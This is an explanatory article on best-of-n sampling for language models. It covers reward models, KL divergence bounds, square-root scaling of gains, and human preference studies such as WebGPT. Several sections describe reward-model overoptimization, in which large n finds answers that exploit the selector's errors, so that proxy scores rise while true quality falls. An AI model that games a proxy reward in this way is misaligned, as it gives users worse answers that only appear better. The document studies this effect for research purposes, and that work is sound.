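# How much best-of-n sampling improves language model outputs as n grows

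## What is best-of-n sampling, and how is its gain measured?

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining it. The method draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. It is also called rejection sampling or reranking. OpenAI researchers were using it by 2020 to test automatic measures of summary quality, and it is now a common way to use extra computation when a model answers. Drawing more answers raises the chance that at least one is good, but each additional answer helps less than the one before, and a person or program has to recognise the good one. The reported gain therefore depends on n, on who or what chooses the answer, and on how improvement is measured.

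### The procedure

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give the definition in current use. It comes to four steps.

1. Take a prompt and a language model. The unmodified model is the *reference policy* ("policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers).
2. Draw n answers from it independently, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
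3. Score every answer with a *selector*. This is usually a learned reward model, but a test suite, an AI judge or a person can do the job.
4. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

Suppose n is 4 and the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The scores below are invented, and so are the marks out of ten that a panel of physicists might give the same answers.

| Answer | Selector's score | Panel's mark |
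|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 4 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 |
| C | 1.1 | 8 |
| D | 1.9 | 7 |

The selector picks D, which is better than the average of the four, 6. C is better still, and a selector that ranked the four as the panel did would have picked it.

Drawing n answers takes roughly n times the computation of drawing one, plus the scoring. The wait need not grow n-fold, because a server with spare capacity can generate independent answers in parallel. It still grows somewhat because, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, a batch finishes only when its longest answer does, and the longest answer tends to get longer as n grows.

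### Reward models, and what they stand in for

Summaries and advice don't come with tests, as code often does, and human judges are too slow to read every candidate, so the usual selector is a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method. Labellers see two summaries of the same Reddit post and choose the better one. Training adjusts the reward model to make log(1 + e^(−d)) small, where d is the score of the preferred summary minus the score of the other. A score gap of 1 then corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring text, and a gap of 2 to 88%. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used the same method for a version of GPT-3 that browses the web and answers questions with references,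 training on about 16,000 comparisons and counting a tie as a 50% preference.

Such training determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on a single prompt does not change the loss. Jacobson and colleagues stress that raw scores are therefore not comparable between prompts, so averaging them over many prompts needs some care. Best-of-n selection is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. Stiennon and colleagues noted that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves the selected answer unchanged.

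The selector maximises a *proxy score*, which may not match the real quality that the user wants. A reward model has limited capacity and learns from a modest number of comparisons over a narrow range of texts. In one test, Stiennon and colleagues compared the title of a Reddit post with the same title pasted in twice. Their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters gave the single title the higher score only 58.4% of the time.

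Reward models have improved since. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists five strong ones that score between 83.2 and 95.0 out of 100 on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. They still misorder between one pair in twenty and one in six. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a harder successor, found that accuracy is a strong signal of how useful a reward model is for best-of-n, but a less reliable one when developers train a model against it. However, the error rate on ordinary pairs doesn't measure how often a reward model is wrong about the answer it picks from a large sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger n makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

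Measuring how far a proxy reward diverges from quality requires an independent measure of quality, and human labels are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated one large reward model as the ground truth, used it to label pairs of answers, and trained other reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. The large model's score is called the *gold reward*. It can be computed for any number of answers at almost no cost, which makes it practical to test very large n. Strictly, gold reward measures agreement with a larger reward model, and human judgment affects it only through the comparisons used to train that model.

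### Gain, win rate and pass rate

The most direct measure of improvement is the mean gain, which is the average quality of the selected answers minus the average quality of single draws. Since reward scores have no natural unit, it helps to divide the gain by the *within-prompt spread* σ, the standard deviation of real quality among answers to the same prompt. In the sky example, σ is about 1.6 marks, so D's advantage of one mark over the average is a gain of 0.63σ. Gao and colleagues do something similar, shifting every reward model's scores so that the reference policy averages 0 and rescaling the gold scores to a variance of 1. If such a variance pools answers to many prompts, it also includes differences between prompts, such as difficulty, that choosing among answers to the same prompt cannot change.

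*Win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats a fresh single draw from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. The reference policy scores 50% against itself. Win rate has no units and corresponds to rank, so an answer that scores higher than 90% of what the model would produce for that prompt has a 90% win rate against a fresh draw. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer win rate to average true reward because it is closer to how developers train and test reward models, and because average true reward may mean little in many practical settings. However, win rate ignores margins, so an answer scores 100% whether it is slightly or vastly better than every rival.

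The win rate also depends on who judges. Against an answer picked at random from the four in the table, including D itself, D wins 87.5% of the time by the selector's scores and 62.5% by the panel's marks. When the selector judges its own choices, the win rate against a newly sampled answer depends on little besides n and cannot exceed n/(n+1), so a win rate is evidence of quality only when someone other than the selector judges.

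Pass rate is a simpler measure for tasks with right and wrong answers. *Coverage*, or pass@n, is the chance that at least one of n answers is correct. If a single draw is correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates coverage of 97% for p = 0.3 and n = 10, and 99.5% for p = 0.1 and n = 50. Best-of-n reaches these pass rates only if the selector always picks a correct answer when there is one. In the sky example, if a mark of 8 counts as a pass, the four answers include a pass (C), but best-of-4 returns a fail (D).

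### KL divergence as a measure of selection pressure

The remaining measure, *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), expresses how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs away from the reference policy, whether or not the outputs improved. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the answers that best-of-n returns. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one bit equal to about 0.69 nats.

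OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* compares best-of-n sampling with drawing answers until one falls in a chosen set, such as the top 1% by score. For this second method, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability, which for the top 1% is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

The well-known formula for best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, can be derived from the ranks of the answers. Each answer's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. If no single answer has noticeable probability and no two tie, the rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below τ only when all n do, which happens with probability τⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the best draw's rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since a single draw has density 1, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection multiplies the chance of returning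 an answer of rank u. With n = 16, answers at the very top become 16 times as likely, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

Under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ the average of log u is −1/n, and the formula follows.

| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | Hard cut with the same KL |
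|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | top 82% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | top 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | top 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | top 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | top 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | top 0.0045% |

The KL divergence from the original model grows logarithmically with n. Beyond small n, each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds about 2.3 nats, which is why OpenAI regards best-of-n as suitable only for a small amount of optimisation. Researchers still like to plot results against KL, partly because the proxy score grows roughly with its square root.

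The formula for KL does not include the score. A selector that always took the longest answer would produce the same KL as one that always took the truest, so a large KL is not evidence that the outputs improved. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against the same reward model uses far more KL than best-of-n, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. A change to a model can raise KL without affecting anything the reward depends on.

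### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula in a footnote, without proof, and later papers treated it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, and a reward that favours 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The exact KL divergence is log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of a two-way choice. This is 0.13 nats at n = 2, 0.46 at n = 4 and 0.69 at n = 16. It never exceeds log 2, or one bit, because best-of-n soon returns 1 almost every time and further draws barely change the result. The formula gives 0.19, 0.64 and 1.84 for the same n and keeps rising without limit.

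The general proof uses the same observation. An answer with nonzero probability occupies a range of ranks, from a to b, whose width equals that probability. Best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. In the integral above, the density is higher at the upper end of the range than at the lower end, although every point in the range stands for the same text. For each range, this adds to the true KL divergence an excess of bⁿ − aⁿ times another KL divergence, the one between the tilted density within the range and a uniform density. KL divergences are never negative, so summing over the ranges gives the bound.

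Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite set of outputs and no tied rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the bound differently, without either assumption. It also shows that the bound is exact if there are infinitely many possible outputs, each has a different reward, and the reward distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. OpenAI had attached a similar condition to the formula, that no single output has positive probability (no "point masses"). A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit never meets OpenAI's condition, so in practice the only question is how far the bound is from the true value.

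For long answers, the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is usually negligible. If no answer has probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For δ of one in a billion and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.002 nats. At n = 60,000 the same δ gives a bound of 7.2 nats, which is too weak to be useful, but several paragraphs of free text will normally have a probability far below one in a billion. When n times the probability of the top-scoring answer is well above 1, the gap grows at least as fast as the logarithm of that product. Beirami and colleagues tried the prompt "What is the capital of France?" on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, and found the formula already loose at n of about 20.

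Pass/fail selectors are the other problem case, even when the answers are long. All passing answers tie, and picking among them at random moves the distribution no further than sampling only passing answers would. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the pass rate of a single draw. For p = 0.3, that limit is 1.2 nats at any n. Rank also stops working as a win rate because so many comparisons are ties.

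Plots of reward against KL divergence that rely on the formula place best-of-n too far to the right, so they overstate the KL divergence it needs to reach a given reward. Its true trade-off between reward and KL divergence is at least as good as the published one.

### Reading the whole curve from one pool of answers

In an appendix to the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues describe an efficient way to measure how quality changes with n. They draw one pool of N answers to a question and consider every possible subset of size n. Each subset is a fair trial of best-of-n, so the average quality of the subsets' winners is an unbiased estimate of the quality best-of-n achieves on that question. The same pool can be reused for every n up to N, whereas running best-of-n separately at each n would take 64 new answers for every measurement at n = 64.

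The average over subsets can be computed without listing them. If the pool is sorted by proxy score from worst (rank 1) to best (rank N), the answer at rank i has the highest score in a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight in the average is therefore C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For N = 4 and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

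For the four answers about the sky, these weights give an expected panel mark of 4 × 0 + 5/6 + 8/3 + 7/2 = 7 for best-of-2. The expected mark is 6 for a single draw, 7.25 for best-of-3 and 7 for best-of-4. The expected proxy score rises with each increase in n, from 0.63 to 1.37, 1.70 and 1.90. Between n = 3 and n = 4, the proxy score rises while quality, as measured by the panel mark, falls, which is called *overoptimization*.

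The method needs a quality score for every answer in the pool. Nakano and colleagues got these scores from a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparison data so that it would not share all the errors of the first. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate quality at large enough n, because selection would eventually favor answers that the second model also overrated. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator, with gold reward as the measure of quality.

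Curves made this way look smooth, which can be misleading. All the points come from the same answers, so a pool with unusually good answers raises the estimates at neighbouring values of n together. The estimates are also least certain at the largest values of n. When n equals N, there is only one subset, so the estimate for each question rests on a single answer. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, as does drawing a pool several times larger than the largest n of interest.

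## Why does the score grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence?

The square root follows from assuming that the scores of a model's answers to one prompt are normally distributed. The density at x standard deviations above the average is then proportional to e^(−x²/2). The best of n draws is roughly a one-in-n answer, so x²/2 is near log n and x is near √(2 log n). For large n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the score grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

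This reasoning applies only to the score that the selector maximises. How closely real quality follows that score depends on the selector's errors, as Gui, Shao and colleagues show in *Whether or Where?* (2026).

### The best of n draws from a bell curve

If σ is the standard deviation of the score among answers to one prompt, the expected gain in score is σ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, this expected maximum is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger n, computing it generally requires numerical integration. The standard deviation of the score matches the spread of real quality only if the selector is perfect.

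| n | Expected gain in score | σ√(2·KL) | Gain as a share of σ√(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ | 91% |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 1.55σ | 92% |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% |
| 64 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% |

The gain stays just below σ√(2·KL) throughout. The cruder estimate σ√(2 log n) is much too high at small n (1.18σ for two draws) and still too high at n = 1,000 (3.72σ). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives the standard correction from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. In units of σ, the distribution of the maximum is centred below √(2 log n) by (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)). This correction is 0.60 at n = 1,000 and still 0.49 at a million, so the cruder estimate improves very slowly.

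Each doubling of n raises the score by less than the one before. Going from one answer to two adds 0.56σ, and the next three doublings add 0.47σ, 0.39σ and 0.34σ. Going from 500 to 1,000 adds only 0.20σ but requires 500 more answers. From n = 4 upwards, a doubling adds about 0.69σ/√(2 log n), where 0.69 is log 2.

The number of answers needed rises steeply with the target gain. An expected gain of 1σ takes 4 answers, 2σ takes 27, 3σ takes about 440 and 4σ takes about 18,000. Each further σ multiplies the number of answers by a larger factor, first about 7, then 16, then 41. Gui and colleagues advise pursuing gains of this kind only when samples take little compute to generate.

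σ varies between prompts. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to a question, σ is small and the gain is small at any n, while an open-ended request may gain a lot. If every prompt has bell-shaped scores, the average gain over many prompts is the average σ times the same expected maximum. The curve therefore keeps its shape, but the σ in it is the average of the within-prompt values, not the spread of all scores pooled together, which is usually larger.

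### Where the ceiling comes from

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof that σ√(2·KL) is a ceiling. Write Q for the reference policy and P for the policy after selection. For any function f of the answer,

(average of f under P) ≤ KL + log(average of e^f under Q).

The average of e^f under Q equals the average of e^f × Q/P under P. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q is at least the average under P of f − log(P/Q), which equals the average of f under P minus the KL divergence.

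Now let f be t times the amount by which an answer's score exceeds the reference average, for some positive number t. When scores are normal, the average of e^f under Q is e^(t²σ²/2). Substituting this and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The inequality holds for every t, so the best bound comes from the t that minimizes the right-hand side. Increasing t shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The minimum is at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where each term equals σ√(KL/2), so the bound is σ√(2·KL).

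The ceiling applies to every way of changing the model's output distribution, including reinforcement learning, because the proof doesn't depend on drawing n answers. Mroueh, who derived the ceiling in 2024, points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. The proof also works for scores that aren't exactly normal, as long as the average of e^f is no larger than e^(t²σ²/2), a condition called sub-Gaussian tails. For such scores, the σ in this condition can be larger than the standard deviation, so a ceiling computed from the measured standard deviation may be too low.

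Mroueh also shows that if the score's upper tail is at least as heavy as that of some bell curve, the gain is at least proportional to √(log n) for large enough n. Without this lower bound, the actual gain could be far below the ceiling. Together, the two bounds imply that when the upper tail lies between those of two bell curves, the gain grows as √(log n), up to a constant factor.

Best-of-n gains slightly less than the maximum possible for its KL because it narrows the distribution of scores as well as shifting it. The policy with the highest average score for a given KL is an *exponential tilt*, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to 1, with a smaller λ giving a stronger push. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tilt shifts the curve to the right without changing its width, and the gain is exactly σ√(2·KL). Best-of-16 raises the average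 by 1.77σ with a KL of 1.84 nats, while a tilt could achieve the same gain with 1.56 nats. The extra 0.28 nats come from narrowing the spread of the returned scores to about 0.54σ, which doesn't raise their average.

The shortfall can be much larger when there are few possible answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. A single draw has an average reward of 0.086. Best-of-4 averages 0.239 at a KL of 0.42 nats, while a tilt with the same KL averages 0.318. Best-of-4 uses only the order of the rewards, so it raises the second answer from 20% to 50% of outputs and the much better third answer only from 5% to 19%. The tilt leaves the second answer at about 19% and raises the third to 34%. In this example, best-of-n approaches the tilt only when n is around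 50.

A toy model in the same paper shows why KL is more informative than n here. An answer consists of m independent parts, and its score is the average of the parts' scores. Averaging shrinks the spread, so if each part has bell-shaped scores with spread s, whole answers have a spread of only s/√m. With 100 parts, best-of-16 over whole answers gains 0.18s. Picking the best of 16 for each part separately gains 1.77s from the same amount of generated text. This second method uses 100 times the KL and gains √100 = 10 times as much, as the square-root law predicts. The paper acknowledges that the parts of real text depend on one another and that rewards almost certainly do not add up so neatly.

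### What the measured curves look like

The pattern first appeared clearly in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues compare their results with training runs from earlier in 2022, which trained chat assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to raise a learned preference score. The score rose almost linearly with √KL, and the lines for different models were roughly parallel when the models shared one reward model. KL in those runs was typically below 100 nats. Best-of-n could cover only the bottom of that range, since reaching 30 nats would take about 30 trillion answers.

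The developers explained the straight line of reward against √KL by considering a small change δ to the policy. KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and cannot be negative, so it has no linear term and is roughly proportional to δ² when δ is small. The reward generally does have a linear term, because nobody had optimised the original model for this reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. The change in reward is therefore roughly proportional to δ, and so to √KL. The developers also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward, which Mroueh's theorem later confirmed for sub-Gaussian scores.

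The expansion holds near the starting point for any distribution of scores, but it cannot explain why the score would keep growing in proportion to √KL far from there. Best-of-1,000 is far from the starting point, because it makes the top-ranked answers almost 1,000 times as likely. If the score still follows √KL at that distance, the likelier reason is that the upper tail of the score distribution falls off roughly like that of a bell curve.

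The evidence is less consistent for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues used proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and in one experiment went up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Their proxy scores eventually became roughly linear in √KL for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. However, a straight line through the origin "did not work well" for best-of-n, although it looked right. The curves bent at small KL, some very small reward models and datasets produced outliers, and predictions extrapolated from low KL were systematically too low at high KL. Their formula for gold reward, which eventually declined, fit much better. Gao and colleagues left the form of the proxy curve as an open problem.

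Part of the underestimate would occur even with perfect bell curves. In the table of expected maxima, the gain rises from 91% to 94% of σ√(2·KL), so the true curve steepens slightly. A line from the origin through the n = 16 point predicts a gain of 4.1σ at n = 60,000, while the correct figure is 4.3σ. This error is in the right direction but small. Upper tails a little heavier than a bell curve's would also make the line underestimate the gain.

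### Predicting large n from a small sample

The distribution of scores would give more direct evidence. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, begin an answer to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The model then completed this beginning 5,000 times, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored every completion. They did the same with a second beginning.

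The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a bell curve. When Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all 5,000 scores, R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) was 0.985 in one case and 0.971 in the other. When they fitted a normal tail to the top 20% alone, R² was 0.996 and 0.999. Almost any smooth curve gets a high R² when the data are sorted, as they are here, so the plots are better evidence than the exact R² values. On a logarithmic scale the tail bends downward in a parabola, as a normal density does, while an exponential tail would be straight. Li and colleagues also compared the scores from nine further beginnings with fitted curves by eye. The bulk of those scores was skewed or had many peaks, but the tails were similar.

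All of these pools come from one small model on one competition and contain completions of a fixed beginning. Answers written from scratch have many different beginnings. If the average scores of those beginnings follow a bell curve, and completions vary equally around each average, then the scores of whole answers follow a wider bell curve. Otherwise, the tail of their distribution may have a different shape.

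If the upper tail of the score distribution is normal, we can predict the best score among many answers from only a few, because at large n the best score depends only on the tail. Li and colleagues' method has three steps.

1. Draw m answers, score them, and keep the scores in the top tenth.
2. Find the bell curve whose top tenth would have the same mean and standard deviation. For a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.755σ above the centre and has a standard deviation of 0.411σ.
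3. Predict the best of n as the centre of that curve plus σ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

Suppose the top tenth of 500 scores has a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.82 (invented numbers). Then σ is 0.82/0.411, or about 2.0, and the centre is 6.5 − 1.755 × 2.0, or about 3.0. The predicted best of 1,000 is 3.0 + 2.0 × 3.24, or about 9.5. The centre and σ describe only the fitted curve, so the actual average and spread of the 500 scores may be quite different.

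With high probability, the error is provably at most a constant times √(log n / m) + 0.9ⁿ. The second term comes from the irregular bulk of the scores and is negligible by n = 100. Raising n from a thousand to a million increases the first term by only 41%, and quadrupling the sample size m halves it. The constant depends on the unknown distribution, so the bound shows how the error scales but not how large it is in points of reward.

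Li and colleagues also tested the predictions in practice by using them to choose which of several beginnings should get the rest of a budget of 500 answers per problem. The best scores summed to 91.2 over the test problems, compared with 61.5 when they chose the beginning by its average score. So the predicted maximum contains information about large n that the average does not. However, a method can rank beginnings well and still be wrong about the score each would reach.

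The error bound assumes that the entire upper tail is exactly normal, which a sample can't verify for n larger than the sample itself. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one answer in 100,000. A pool of 5,000 has only a 5% chance of containing such an answer, but best-of-100,000 returns one 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for curves of real quality and recommend never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

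### Bounded scores and heavier tails

The growth law depends on the upper tail of the score distribution. The table compares the bell curve with a uniform and an exponential distribution, each measured in its own standard deviations.

| n | Even spread over a fixed range | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58σ | 0.56σ | 0.50σ |
| 4 | 1.04σ | 1.03σ | 1.08σ |
| 8 | 1.35σ | 1.42σ | 1.72σ |
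| 16 | 1.53σ | 1.77σ | 2.38σ |
| 64 | 1.68σ | 2.34σ | 3.74σ |
| 1,000 | 1.73σ | 3.24σ | 6.49σ |

The three are almost indistinguishable up to n = 4, so measurements at small n are little help in predicting how the score will behave at large n.

Scores that have a maximum level off as n grows. The share of tests that a program passes cannot exceed 1, for example, and some methods rescale reward-model scores to lie between 0 and 1. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models such scores by the gap between an answer's score and the maximum. For small u, the chance that the gap is smaller than u is roughly u^(1/κ), so a larger κ means more answers lie close to the maximum. The smallest of n gaps is then around n^(−κ), so each doubling of n multiplies the remaining gap by 2^(−κ). For evenly spread scores, κ is 1 and each doubling roughly halves the gap. The σ√(2·KL) ceiling still holds with a suitable σ, since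 bounded scores are sub-Gaussian, but it soon stops being useful because it keeps rising after the score has leveled off.

A score can level off purely because of the scale used to measure it. An S-shaped function that maps a reward model's scores to the range from 0 to 1 preserves their order, so best-of-n picks the same answers with either set of scores. The raw score of those answers may still be growing with √KL after the mapped score has levelled off. Mroueh considers bounded scores unrealistic for reward models, which usually end in a linear layer with unbounded output.

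Exponential tails remove the diminishing returns. The expected maximum of n exponential draws is σ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows like σ log n, so each doubling of n adds about 0.69σ however large n already is. The gain over the average draw approaches σ(KL + 0.58), which is linear in KL. It exceeds the σ√(2·KL) ceiling from n = 5 onwards, which is possible because exponential scores are not sub-Gaussian. For a class of tails that includes the exponential, Mroueh proves a higher ceiling, σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c measures how slowly the tail thins out.

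If the chance of a score above x falls roughly like e^(−x^θ), the best of n scores grows like (log n)^(1/θ). This gives the square root of log n for a bell curve (θ = 2), log n for an exponential tail (θ = 1), and (log n)² for θ = 1/2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) extends the theory of best-of-n to the heavier tails in this family, for which KL no longer controls the gain and must be replaced by a related measure, Rényi divergence. With power-law tails, which are heavier still, the best score grows like a power of n. But for any score with a finite standard deviation σ, the expected gain is at most σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1), which is 1.13σ at n = 4 and 22σ at n = 1,000.

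Evidence is mixed on how heavy the tails of real reward models are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails with a discrete optimisation method and found them consistent with light-tailed error. "Light" usually includes exponential tails, so their result is evidence against power-law tails but doesn't specifically support square-root growth. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* reports experiments that searched directly for high-scoring strings of tokens, and the results suggest that a reward model's weaknesses can create heavy tails. Best-of-n finds such a string only if the reference policy happens to generate it, so the near-normal tails in the pools of Li and colleagues are more relevant at ordinary values of n.

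## How much more do people prefer the best of n?

People prefer the selected answer to a single draw, but by a smaller margin than a perfect selector would produce. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues found that raters preferred the best of 64 WebGPT answers to a single answer 68% of the time, while a perfect selector could reach at most 98.5%. Part of this gap comes from the selector's mistakes, and the rest comes from disagreement among raters. Few studies have collected human judgments at more than one or two values of n, so there is little evidence on how the margin grows with n.

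### Why the win rate cannot exceed n/(n + 1)

If a judge can rank all the answers to a prompt without ties, it will prefer the best-of-n pick to a single answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The comparison involves n + 1 independent answers, which are the single answer and the n that best-of-n chooses from. Each is equally likely to be the judge's favourite, so the single answer is the favourite with probability 1/(n + 1), and it then beats whatever best-of-n picked. A selector that ranks answers exactly as the judge does achieves the maximum win rate, because it loses only when the single answer is the favourite.

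The limit is 66.7% at n = 2, 80% at n = 4, 94.1% at n = 16 and 98.5% at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues prove this limit for a selector that judges its own choices. The argument above doesn't depend on how the selector works, so it also covers a flawed selector and a human judge. If rankings vary between raters, the argument applies to each ranking and therefore to the average, as long as raters don't know which answer is the rival.

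Ties can lower the ceiling on the win rate. Suppose k of the n + 1 answers tie for first place, where k is at least 2, and a tie counts as half a win. The rival answer is one of the k with probability k/(n + 1), in which case best-of-n can at most tie. The win rate is therefore at most 1 − k/(2(n + 1)). For k = 2 this equals n/(n + 1), the same ceiling as without ties, but it is lower for larger k. As n grows, the ceiling approaches 100% minus half the probability that a single answer is in the top group. In Beirami and colleagues' example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the win rate levels off at 75%.

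Reward models seldom give two long texts the same score, so ties barely affect win rates measured with a reward model. People notice fewer differences. If raters see none among the best fifth of a model's answers, and a tie counts as half a win, the win rate cannot pass 90%, however large n is. Forcing raters to choose doesn't raise this limit, because guessing between answers that seem equal also gives half a win on average.

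### Summaries chosen from up to 2,048 candidates

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to compare four selectors for n up to 2,048. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote the candidates, which were summaries of Reddit posts. One selector was ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The other three were reward models: one with 1.3 billion parameters, one with 6.7 billion, and an earlier version of the smaller one trained on about 75% as much data.

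Labellers compared the selected summaries with those the posts' authors had written. When ROUGE selected the summaries, the preference rate peaked at a smaller n than with any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. Past the peak, quality also fell much faster with ROUGE. The results were published only as a graph, so the comparison between selectors is more useful than any single rate.

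ROUGE may have done badly partly because it often disagreed with labellers even on ordinary pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from a model trained only on human examples, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. For summaries from a better model, trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time.

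The n/(n + 1) ceiling doesn't apply to these curves because the model's summaries competed against human-written ones instead of other samples from the model. Without selection, the model's win rate could be well below 50%. Even a supervised model about ten times larger won only 43% of such comparisons.

The study also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, even though reinforcement learning had produced a larger KL divergence, as it also did in later experiments by Gao and colleagues. For this task, then, average reward predicted human preference better than KL divergence did.

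### WebGPT's 68%

Nakano and colleagues compared selected answers with answers the same model gave without selection, so their results can be compared with the ceiling. The largest WebGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Raters read both answers and their references, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

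The 68% preference for best-of-64 is odds of about 2 to 1, while the ceiling is 64 to 1. If the selector were perfect and the raters perfectly consistent, choosing from just over two answers would be enough to reach 68%.

The researchers also collected human preferences for best-of-4 and best-of-16, but they plotted the results without listing the values. If scores and rating errors follow bell curves and the selector is equally reliable at every n, a win rate of 68% at n = 64 implies about 58% at n = 4 and 64% at n = 16. The highest possible win rates at n = 4 and n = 16 are 80% and 94.1%. On these assumptions, going from 4 answers to 64 adds about 10 percentage points, slightly more than the 8 points gained by going from 1 answer to 4.

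Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did less well, with raters preferring its answers to the original model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 benefits from using more computation per question, which allows the model to visit many more websites and the results to be judged with hindsight. They add that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitation-trained model and its best-of-n versions, which may have made it harder to exploit by sampling than by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over best-of-n alone. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

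People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The original model learned by imitating these demonstrators, and imitation alone would not normally be expected to exceed 50%.

The same computation can be used to sample more answers or to run a larger model. To compare the two, Nakano and colleagues replaced human ratings with scores from the second reward model, the one they used for their pooled estimates. Sampling more than one answer was usually an efficient use of computation, as long as the number wasn't too large. The efficient combinations included 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from the largest.

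A 68% preference corresponds to 0.75 points on the reward model's scale, and doubling the language model's parameters added roughly 0.09 points. At that rate, selecting the best of 64 answers helped about as much as going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters. But each doubling of n adds less than the one before, so a larger model eventually becomes the better use of computation.

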